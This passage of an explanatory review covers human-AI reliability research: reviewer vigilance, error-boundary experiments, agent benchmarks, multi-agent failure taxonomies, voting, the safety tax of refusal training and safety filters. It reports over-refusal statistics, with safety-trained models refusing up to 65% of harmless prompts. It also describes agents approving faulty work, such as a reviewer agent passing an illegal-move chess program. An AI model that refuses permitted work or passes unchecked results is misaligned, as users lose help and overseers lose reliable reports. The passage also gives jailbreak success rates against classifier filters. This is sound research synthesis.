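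A decline in people's vigilance can sometimes cancel out an improvement in reliability. If a system fails on 10% of cases and its reviewer catches nine in ten failures, 1% of cases go wrong unnoticed. Cutting the failure rate to 1% could not raise that figure, even if the reviewer stopped catching failures altogether. But if the failure rate falls from 2% to 1% and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a failure, goes from catching nine in ten to catching half, unnoticed failures rise from 0.2% of cases to 0.5%. An improvement can increase unnoticed failures only if the new failure rate is higher than the old rate of unnoticed failures, so small improvements to a closely checked system carry the most risk.

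In this calculation, the harm from each failure is fixed. If people have also forgotten how to do the work, each failure does more harm, and a larger improvement could also make things worse overall.

### Whether it helps to know where the system fails

Users seldom see the list of failure modes that engineers draw up. Several research groups have tested whether people do better when they know those failure modes or can work them out.

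In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which workers recruited online watch objects pass along an assembly line and say whether each is defective. An AI called Marvin suggests an answer. A worker who accepts it gains 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. The worker can instead press a button that computes the correct answer but pays nothing. Workers have no way to judge the objects on their own, so they can only learn when to distrust Marvin.

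By the formula from the delegation model, these payoffs put the break-even accuracy for unchecked use at 80%. If Marvin is right exactly 80% of the time, a worker who always accepts its answers earns nothing on average, the same as a worker who never accepts them. A worker who knows which 20% to refuse earns 3.2 cents a round, so in this game all of the gain from using the system can come from knowing when it fails.

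Bansal and colleagues varied Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Teams scored higher when one rule described the errors (for example, Marvin fails on small circles) than when two were needed, and scores generally fell as the number of object features increased. One worker decided early on that Marvin failed on small red circles. After losing money on small blue ones, the worker made a separate rule for those, and realised that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake on a red one.

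Randomness in Marvin's errors could stop workers from learning. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, workers' choices improved over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. This is discouraging for language models, whose errors probably aren't confined to cases that fit a simple rule.

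It also gives some experimental support to Rabanser and colleagues' argument that a consistent agent is worth more than an erratic one of equal accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, go further and argue for giving up a little accuracy if that makes a system predictable. Under Marvin's payoffs, giving up much more accuracy could be worthwhile. An AI that is right 75% of the time and fails only where the worker expects it to would earn the worker 3 cents a round, while one that is right 90% of the time and fails at random would earn 2 cents.

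Repairs can make this kind of knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in the same style of game, in which Marvin started out 80% accurate and then received an update that made it more accurate. Team performance improved when the update left the error boundary where workers had learned to expect it, but fell when the update introduced errors in new places, despite Marvin's higher accuracy.

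For example, suppose that under the payoffs above, an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the remaining errors all fall on objects it used to get right. Workers who stick to their old rule will accept every one of those errors. Their earnings will fall from 3.2 cents a round to 1.2 until they learn the new pattern, even though tests of Marvin alone would show half as many errors.

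Finding and repairing failures therefore has a drawback that tests of the system alone don't reveal, even though it looked like the cheapest kind of reliability work in the refund shop. Developers can reduce this problem by retraining the model with a penalty for new errors on cases the old version got right, though accuracy may then improve less. They can also tell users what has changed.

Cabrera and colleagues tested short on-screen warnings about the types of items an AI was bad at. They recruited 225 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning whenever an item was of a type the AI was bad at, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words. The warning might say that the model was 20% accurate on items of this type.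 The AI was a mock-up whose preset answers were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten items it was meant to be bad at, or 73% overall.

The AI's answers alone did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy in any of the three jobs, as you might expect from an aid so close to the break-even point. People who also saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on hotel reviews and 0 to 16 on birds (95% confidence intervals). They did no better on satellite images, where people already scored around 90% without help.

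Some of this gain unexpectedly came from items without warnings. On hotel reviews, people did better only on these items, seemingly because the warnings on other items made them readier to trust the AI when there was no warning. They also missed the chance to reverse the AI's answer when it was usually wrong. If an AI is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, giving the opposite answer is right 80% of the time.

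The evidence that the warnings themselves helped is weaker than the headline result suggests. In none of the jobs was there a significant difference in overall accuracy between people who saw the AI with warnings and people who saw it without, which is the comparison that isolates the warnings' effect. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clearest evidence for the warnings comes from the woodpeckers, where the warning undid the damage that the AI's bad advice had caused.

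Cabrera and colleagues also explain why developers may not simply fix a weak spot they know about. Retraining could break something else, and the necessary data can be expensive or hard to find. A warning can serve as a stopgap, but Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping warnings few because people who see them constantly stop reading them, a well-known problem in hospitals.

Mozannar and colleagues gave people the information in a training session before the task instead of on the screen. Their method first collects people's answers without the AI and records of when they rely on it. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases where people trust the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. New users study these descriptions, along with advice to use or ignore the AI in each kind of case. On a task of finding traffic lights in noisy road images, this training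 raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the training had no effect, and showing people the recommendations during the task without any training made them do worse.

The difference may arise because people can easily tell that a picture is dark or blurred, but find it hard to recognise an exam question as the sort a program gets wrong. Working out the pattern for yourself is harder still. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants wrote their own descriptions of the AI's weak areas, and only half got them right. Those who did later performed better, though they may have been more capable to begin with.

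General education about AI looks like a poor substitute for knowing how a particular model fails. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. Such training teaches people that models make mistakes, whereas Marvin's users benefited from knowing which mistakes one model made. The trial is consistent with the older results on over-reliance, but it doesn't test whether simple error boundaries or specific warnings help people who work with language models. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared patterns of AI error, so the lessons from Marvin are still tentative for language models.

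### Recruited participants and trained operators

Cabrera and colleagues' participants labelled 30 items in about 15 minutes for $2. If the AI had failed once in a thousand items, 97% of them would never have seen it fail. Showing each person one failure on average would have taken 1,000 items and more than eight hours per person. Experimenters avoid this problem by making their aids fail often, so short experiments provide the least evidence about systems that almost never fail, where over-reliance should be worst.

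These experiments also leave out most of what an experienced operator brings to the job. Bansal and colleagues deliberately removed skill from their game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying. An operator with months on one system has far longer to learn how it behaves, and has more to lose from a mistake. Cabrera's participants were still improving in the two tasks where warnings helped, so a quarter-hour session may understate the value of such knowledge. But months without a failure may also dull an operator's attention in a way that an afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce.

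To account for the difference between novices and licensed operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data on licensed operators from simulator experiments and training sessions, as well as using laboratory studies of novices. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the pattern from the 2014 meta-analysis. Crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them significantly worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the plant by the researchers' measure.

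Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve stuck while the computer support kept working, and there is no reason why good support should make people worse at dealing with a stuck valve. They added that the study didn't measure routine performance, that it may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. The first objection seems right, and it makes the simulator study weak evidence about over-reliance. But the meta-analysis is weak evidence about experts, because students took part in 14 of its 18 experiments, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it applies to real work is still an open question.

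In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more data of this kind would help. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce from such experiments how people will perform in complex systems. That may be too pessimistic, at least about the break-even estimate. Rein and colleagues' data include one study of certified air traffic controllers, who got almost no benefit from an aid that was right 67% of the time and a moderate benefit (0.49 standard deviations) from one that was right 75% of the time. Those results fit the estimate from the wider set of experiments, though users are often reminded to check an aid that is wrong in a quarter of cases.

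## Tests of AI agents: repeated runs, injected faults and repairs

Researchers can have an AI agent attempt the same task five times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which is impossible with human participants. They can also break the agent's tools on purpose, reword its instructions, or repair one part of the system and run every task again. Such tests can show whether more capable models become more reliable without special effort, and whether engineers can reduce an agent's failures by studying them. The tests usually leave out the human reviewer, so they don't measure how many failures would reach a customer.

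### Whether capability brings reliability

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings.

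Every agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero for models that allowed it. Any remaining variation then came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

To make conditions worse, the researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. In other runs, they made the agent's tools and logins fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of its data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. A language model also checked the transcripts for broken rules and graded how serious each violation was.

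The study scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2r − 1)², where r is its success rate on that task. An agent that handles a refund request correctly on three attempts out of five therefore scores only 0.04, while one that fails all five times scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Five attempts are also few enough for luck to raise the average score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because on some tasks four or all five attempts would have the same result by chance.

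| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs over five identical runs | Little |
| Robustness | Accuracy under faults, new formats or rewording, divided by ordinary accuracy | Near the maximum for faults and formats in most models; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence against actual success | Better calibration; mixed results at telling successes from failures |
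| Safety | Broken rules and their severity | Fewer violations |

Over these 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. This can matter a lot to an operator, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt will solve nearly all tasks at least once in five attempts, but only about a third all five times.

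Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that most models coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when someone phrased the same request differently. The reason may be that a broken tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while a misread instruction gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Calibration improved noticeably, but agents' confidence got better at separating successes from failures only on τ-bench. On GAIA this separation stayed about the same, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its operator decide which tasks to check. With the payoffs from the delegation model ($10 for a success, $200 for an uncaught failure and $3 for a review), the operator would do best to review everything, earning $6 a task.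 If the agent's confidence separated successes from failures perfectly, the operator could use the confident answers unchecked, discard the rest and earn $9 a task.

Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which was also the highest-ranked failure in the hypothetical refund shop.

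Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula may also contribute to this result. A small model that always fails a hard task scores 1, while a larger model that solves it three times in five scores 0.04, although most users would prefer the larger model.

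The overall score stayed flat partly because of how the researchers calculated it. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the consistency score is an average of consistency in outcomes, actions and costs. Getting the same result every time therefore counts for only a ninth of the total. An agent that solves a task five times by five different routes loses points, even if its user cares only about the answer. Most models were already close to the maximum for handling faults and format changes, so newer ones had little room to improve there. The separate results are more informative than the total, and the most worrying are the low consistency of outcomes and, on GAIA, the agents' failure to get better at recognising their own mistakes.

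Errors in a benchmark can also look like errors by the agent. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Agents were more accurate on these tasks and looked better calibrated, because some agents had scored worse on the faulty tasks for being confident in correct answers.

The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold might change the results. The model that judged rule violations could have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The results stop at mid-2026, and at the doubling rate METR reported in November, time horizons have more than doubled since that cutoff, so the latest models may well do better.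 Consistency will probably improve more slowly than accuracy, as it did over the previous two years.

An operator therefore can't count on the next model to fix inconsistency, and this matters most when nobody checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. The study compares different models, though, so it can't show what reliability work would do for any one of them.

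### Repairs and what they gained

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued failures in multi-agent systems and then tried to repair some of them. In these systems, several agents take roles such as programmer and tester and pass work to one another. The dataset contains more than 1,600 traces, or full records of a run, from seven systems. Human experts read over 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and named the failures as they found them instead of starting from a list. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes.

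To test whether other people could apply the taxonomy, three annotators labelled the same five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After rewriting the definitions, they reached 0.92 and then 0.84 on new traces, which average to the 0.88 that the study reports. Kappa was still 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy. So people can apply these categories consistently, at least after working through the definitions together.

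About two in five failures came from the system's specification or design, such as an agent repeating a step it had already finished. About a third were failures of coordination. In one run, a supervising agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent responsible for the app had read that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed, so the supervisor kept trying. The rest involved checking. One system wrote a chess program that accepted illegal moves, and its reviewing agent passed the program after checking little more than whether the code compiled.

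Cemri and colleagues then made two repairs to ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. They tested it by asking it to write 32 small programs, including chess, sudoku and noughts and crosses. ChatDev originally got eight right. With clearer descriptions of each agent's role it got 11 right, and with an extra check of whether the program did what the user wanted, it got 13. The model, GPT-4o, and the users' requests stayed the same, so any real gain came from the system around the model.

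This is encouraging for the complement hypothesis, but five extra programs is a small gain. If five programs went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result one time in 16. Systems like ChatDev also vary from run to run, so some results would have changed without any repairs. Cemri and colleagues describe the improvements from their repairs as statistically significant overall, but the ChatDev figures alone don't establish that.

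They also claim only modest results for the repairs. ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 programs, and none of the repairs eliminated every failure mode. They think high reliability will require deeper changes to how agents are organised, communicate, remember information and check their work. They conjecture that better models won't be enough, since capable people in a badly run organisation still fail. That may be right for large projects, but GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a current model would probably write most of these games correctly without a team of agents. Engineers repairing ChatDev today might be fixing problems they could avoid by using a single better model.

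The taxonomy deliberately leaves out inefficiency. In one run, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one at a time, although a single request would have returned all ten. This doesn't count as a failure because the agents completed the task. Cemri and colleagues found that such inefficiency sometimes multiplied cost or running time by ten or more. For an operator, that could easily outweigh a gain of a few percentage points in success rate.

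Repairs have produced larger gains where a program can check the answer against explicit rules. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, including work on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints, such as budgets and dates. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, and it sometimes lost track of constraints it had already dealt with. Stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%, and adding outside programs that checked and criticised the plans raised it to about 65% in the best case. The outside checks added far more than the stronger models did, but many jobs have no rules that a program could check so completely.

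Extra structure can also cause failures. Albayaydh and colleagues describe results from a leaderboard for tool use, where some models ran in a special mode meant to produce cleaner tool calls. On tasks that needed several calls, these models got the number of calls wrong about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models given ordinary prompts.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use failures to revise a system's requirements as well as the system itself. Their framework, called REAL, starts from the relation

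D, S ⊨ R

which means that a system S meets its requirements R as long as the assumptions D about its surroundings hold. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, where a learned detector looks for pedestrians and ordinary code applies the brakes. An evolutionary algorithm generates new scenes by combining pedestrians of different sizes with different clothing, directions and weather, and engineers look for scenes in which the car doesn't brake properly. The system had trouble with children, who look small to the detector, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather.

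Engineers can respond by changing the system, for example by adding training images of children. They can also restate the requirement, or narrow the assumptions by excluding extreme fog from the conditions the system is designed for. Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that their framework helps engineers build systems that better match what the people affected by them need. The choice of response matters a great deal for usefulness, though, because a better detector lets the car do more than before, while excluding fog means the car can no longer make some journeys. Both responses count as success under D, S ⊨ R, so anyone measuring the value of such a repair should record how much it narrowed the operating conditions, as well as how many requirements the system now meets.

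### Whether the analysis finds the failures that matter

A repair achieves little if the people who analysed the system chose the wrong failure to fix. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) compares two failure mode and effects analyses that separate teams of hospital staff carried out in the same English NHS trust in 2009. Both covered the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams disagreed about the top five. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with nine in common.

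The overlap between the two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes they missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the teams searched independently and every failure mode was equally easy to think of, there were about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147, to find. Each team found about a third of them, and together they found 83. But some failures are more obvious than others, and both teams likely listed the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

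*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the lists against three years of incident reports from the same trust. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports.

A missed dose, like an unpaid refund in the refund shop, is a harm caused by a failure to act. An analysis that leaves out such failures will make restrictions look harmless.

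The teams' scores didn't match the incident reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams usually rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reports recorded minor harm or none. Some of this disagreement may come from the reports, since staff don't report every error and 22 incidents is a small sample. Multiplying the scores makes such disagreements worse. If the other two scores are both 8, one extra point of severity adds 64 to the product, but if they are 3 and 8, it adds only 24.

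The procedure also takes a lot of staff time. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) reviews the evidence for its use in healthcare. Westgard quotes the paper's estimate that an average analysis takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital test in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Seven of the others fell through because participants didn't have time.

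Shebl and colleagues still think the procedure helps people from different professions understand a process, but they advise hospitals not to rely on it alone. Their evidence comes from one pair of drugs in one trust, and it can't show whether patients would be better or worse off without the analysis. But it is a good reason for engineers to compare any list of imagined failures with records of real ones.

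Engineers who work on agents are better placed to do this because they can keep a complete record of every run, but those records are hard to read. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label traces. When the model was given worked examples, its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.77), although it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked. These labels show only which kinds of failure occur in a trace, and an engineer who wants to repair the system also needs to know where the run went wrong.

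*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. An agent that doesn't find a document may do no lasting damage, because another agent can notice the gap and search again. But if it invents the document's contents, later agents may rely on them. Existing tools tend to flag harmless errors and miss damaging ones. On Who&When, a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, leading methods identified the decisive step only about 15% of the time in ten-step traces, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time, and almost never in traces approaching 100 steps.

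Wang and colleagues have a language model map which steps depend on which, then simulate correcting the suspicious ones to see whether the outcome would change. This improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods, so automated diagnosis is still far from dependable. The method also requires the correct answer, which engineers often have when they investigate a known failure, but which an agent doesn't have while it is still working.

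*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that AI judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they have the same inputs and definitions, so using several judges doesn't settle what the cause was. It also found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so engineers may never learn that a run failed.

Even after correctly diagnosing a failure, engineers may not know how much a repair would help. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy from Cemri and colleagues to agents that carry out investigations, and compares failed runs with successful ones. They differed most in incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result. This happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50%, respectively, with GPT-OSS-120B.

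The gap is weaker evidence for better checking than it looks, because some of it would exist even if checking made no difference. An agent can approve a faulty result only when it has one, and faulty results are more common in runs that fail. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained the same mistake. The only sure way to learn how much better checking would help is to add it and repeat the test, preferably with many more than 32 tasks.

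### Several copies and a vote

Engineers can sometimes avoid diagnosis by having several agents do the same work and taking a vote. This is a form of redundancy, which means duplicating a component so that the system keeps working when one copy fails. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes splitting a job into smaller pieces and using redundant agents and consensus to make the whole system more reliable, instead of improving each agent.

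If agents make mistakes independently and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of nine 99.9%. With the payoffs from the delegation model, an operator who used the output unchecked would lose $11 per task with one agent but earn $4.12 with three, before the cost of running the extra two.

But copies of one model share the same training, and usually the same instructions and documents. If a search returns an out-of-date repair manual, all three copies may follow it. Suppose half of an agent's failures have shared causes like this, so that all the copies fail together on 5% of tasks. A vote of three would then fail 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%, and the operator who expected to earn $4.12 a task would lose $2.10. Adding more copies could not bring the failure rate below 5%, and even at that rate the operator would lose 50 cents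 a task.

Separately written software has the same problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities had independently written 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers made similar mistakes on the difficult parts. Using models from different companies may help, but an operator shouldn't assume that the models' errors are unrelated.

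Repeated runs can show in advance how much voting might help. If an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, its copies will agree on every task and voting will change nothing. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, a majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, and more attempts will raise that further. Voting makes results worse on questions the agent usually gets wrong, with a 40% chance of being right falling to 32% with five votes. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found therefore gives redundancy some room to help, because voting can remove some erratic failures, though not consistent ones.

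Letting agents confer before they vote can remove this advantage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which agents criticised each other's views and suppressed a correct minority opinion, and another in which they settled on a midpoint to reach agreement. These two cases don't show how often this happens, but they fit the argument in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that interaction between agents can amplify existing failures and create new ones.

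Many tasks can't be settled by a vote. Three agents can agree that a customer is owed $43.20, but if they each reorganise a large program, they will produce three different programs, and somebody has to choose between them. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither more reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their attempts had succeeded. An operator who has no dependable test and picks one of three attempts at random will succeed no more often than with a single attempt, at three times the cost.

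## Model experiments on the cost of safety training, filters and abstention

Unlike running several copies of an agent, safety training changes the underlying model. Developers train the model further on how to respond to harmful requests, usually by refusing, and this can make it worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers call this loss of ability an alignment tax or safety tax.

### Safety training and reasoning

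The early findings were mixed. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and reading comprehension. Mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss. The same year, Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at many tasks but left large ones as good as before, or better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of such losses, known as the alignment tax. The best remedy they tested was merging models, usually by averaging their weights.

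Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested the same question on a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained the open model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response was a short stock thought followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning.

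DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on maths and science questions fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on science questions by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

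Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training lowered accuracy because another model or a person had usually written the examples, so the model learned an unfamiliar writing style along with the refusals. They had the model rephrase each example in its own words, then trained it on the rephrased versions. With DirectRefusal, this recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy in a smaller version of s1.1, and the safety score fell by 3 points.

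Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the training examples the same but limited how much of the model the training could change. They froze the original weights and trained a very small add-on (a "rank-1" update, the simplest change one can make to a table of weights). On three models, training the add-on with DirectRefusal made the model about as safe as full training did. Reasoning stayed close to the original, with slight drops in some tests and gains in others. The method did not work on models trained to follow instructions instead of to reason. The researchers' explanation is that refusing is a simple behaviour that a small update can teach, while reasoning is too complex for such an update to disrupt much.

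The most recent method, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trains on safety and reasoning together. At each step the training program calculates a change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two pull in opposite directions, so that g_s · g_r is negative, the program replaces the safety change with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

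which removes the part that would harm reasoning. The table puts these results side by side. Each group used its own tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Training | Model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 63.4% → 32.5% | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 63.4% → 56.3% | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 57.8% → 18.5% | 38.3 → 99.5 |
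| DirectRefusal, rephrased | s1.1-7B | 57.8% → 48.7% | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% → 64.8% | 44.0 → 92.8 |

Sun and colleagues' two other small models gained slightly in accuracy, and a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. So a large safety tax on reasoning looks like a result of crude training rather than something every developer has to accept. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a 2025 paper on the reverse problem, argues that one kind of reasoning training can avoid making a model less safe.

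Most of these models are small, and the researchers who proposed each remedy also tested it. Huang and colleagues also describe their procedure, with safety training added at the end, as a simplified version of how companies work. The experiments don't show how much reasoning ability, if any, the largest commercial models lose.

### Refusing harmless requests

After safety training, a model may refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about which doses of a drug are dangerous. A maths test wouldn't reveal this over-refusal. Researchers usually measure it with questions that only look dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Sun and colleagues tested several safety-trained models on three sets of these questions.

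| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The method that barely affected reasoning therefore made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training more than halved these refusals and lowered safety by only 3 points, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as before safety training. Switching from STAR-1 to this mix would improve both safety and usefulness. These refusal rates come from prompts that researchers chose because they are easy to misjudge, and the rate on ordinary requests is probably much lower.

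OpenAI changed what it was asking the model to judge. Its older models decided whether a request looked malicious, then either complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which the company's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the same question came in more suspicious wording. Under the replacement, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, the model learns to judge its own answer. During training each answer earns a reward of

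r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Both earn 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, so the model learns to give that instead. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative.

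To test the idea, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Both answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each, and another model graded the answers. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones.

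The big gain, on malicious requests, is the least relevant to legitimate users. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a refusal that adds some safety advice, so a model can gain a point just by adding that advice. The human ratings are more persuasive. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time.

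Results got slightly worse in one category, malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than before. Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-5, which had the new training, was safer and more helpful than o3, but those models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is good evidence for the complement hypothesis because it shows that a better training method can improve safety and helpfulness at once. However, both versions had safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how a model without any would have scored.

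### Filters that got cheaper

A safety filter can work without changing the model's training. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules for what to allow and block. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a version practical enough to deploy refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations and increased the computing required by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

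Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three later designs, which they compare with their own rebuilt copy of the original.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
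| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

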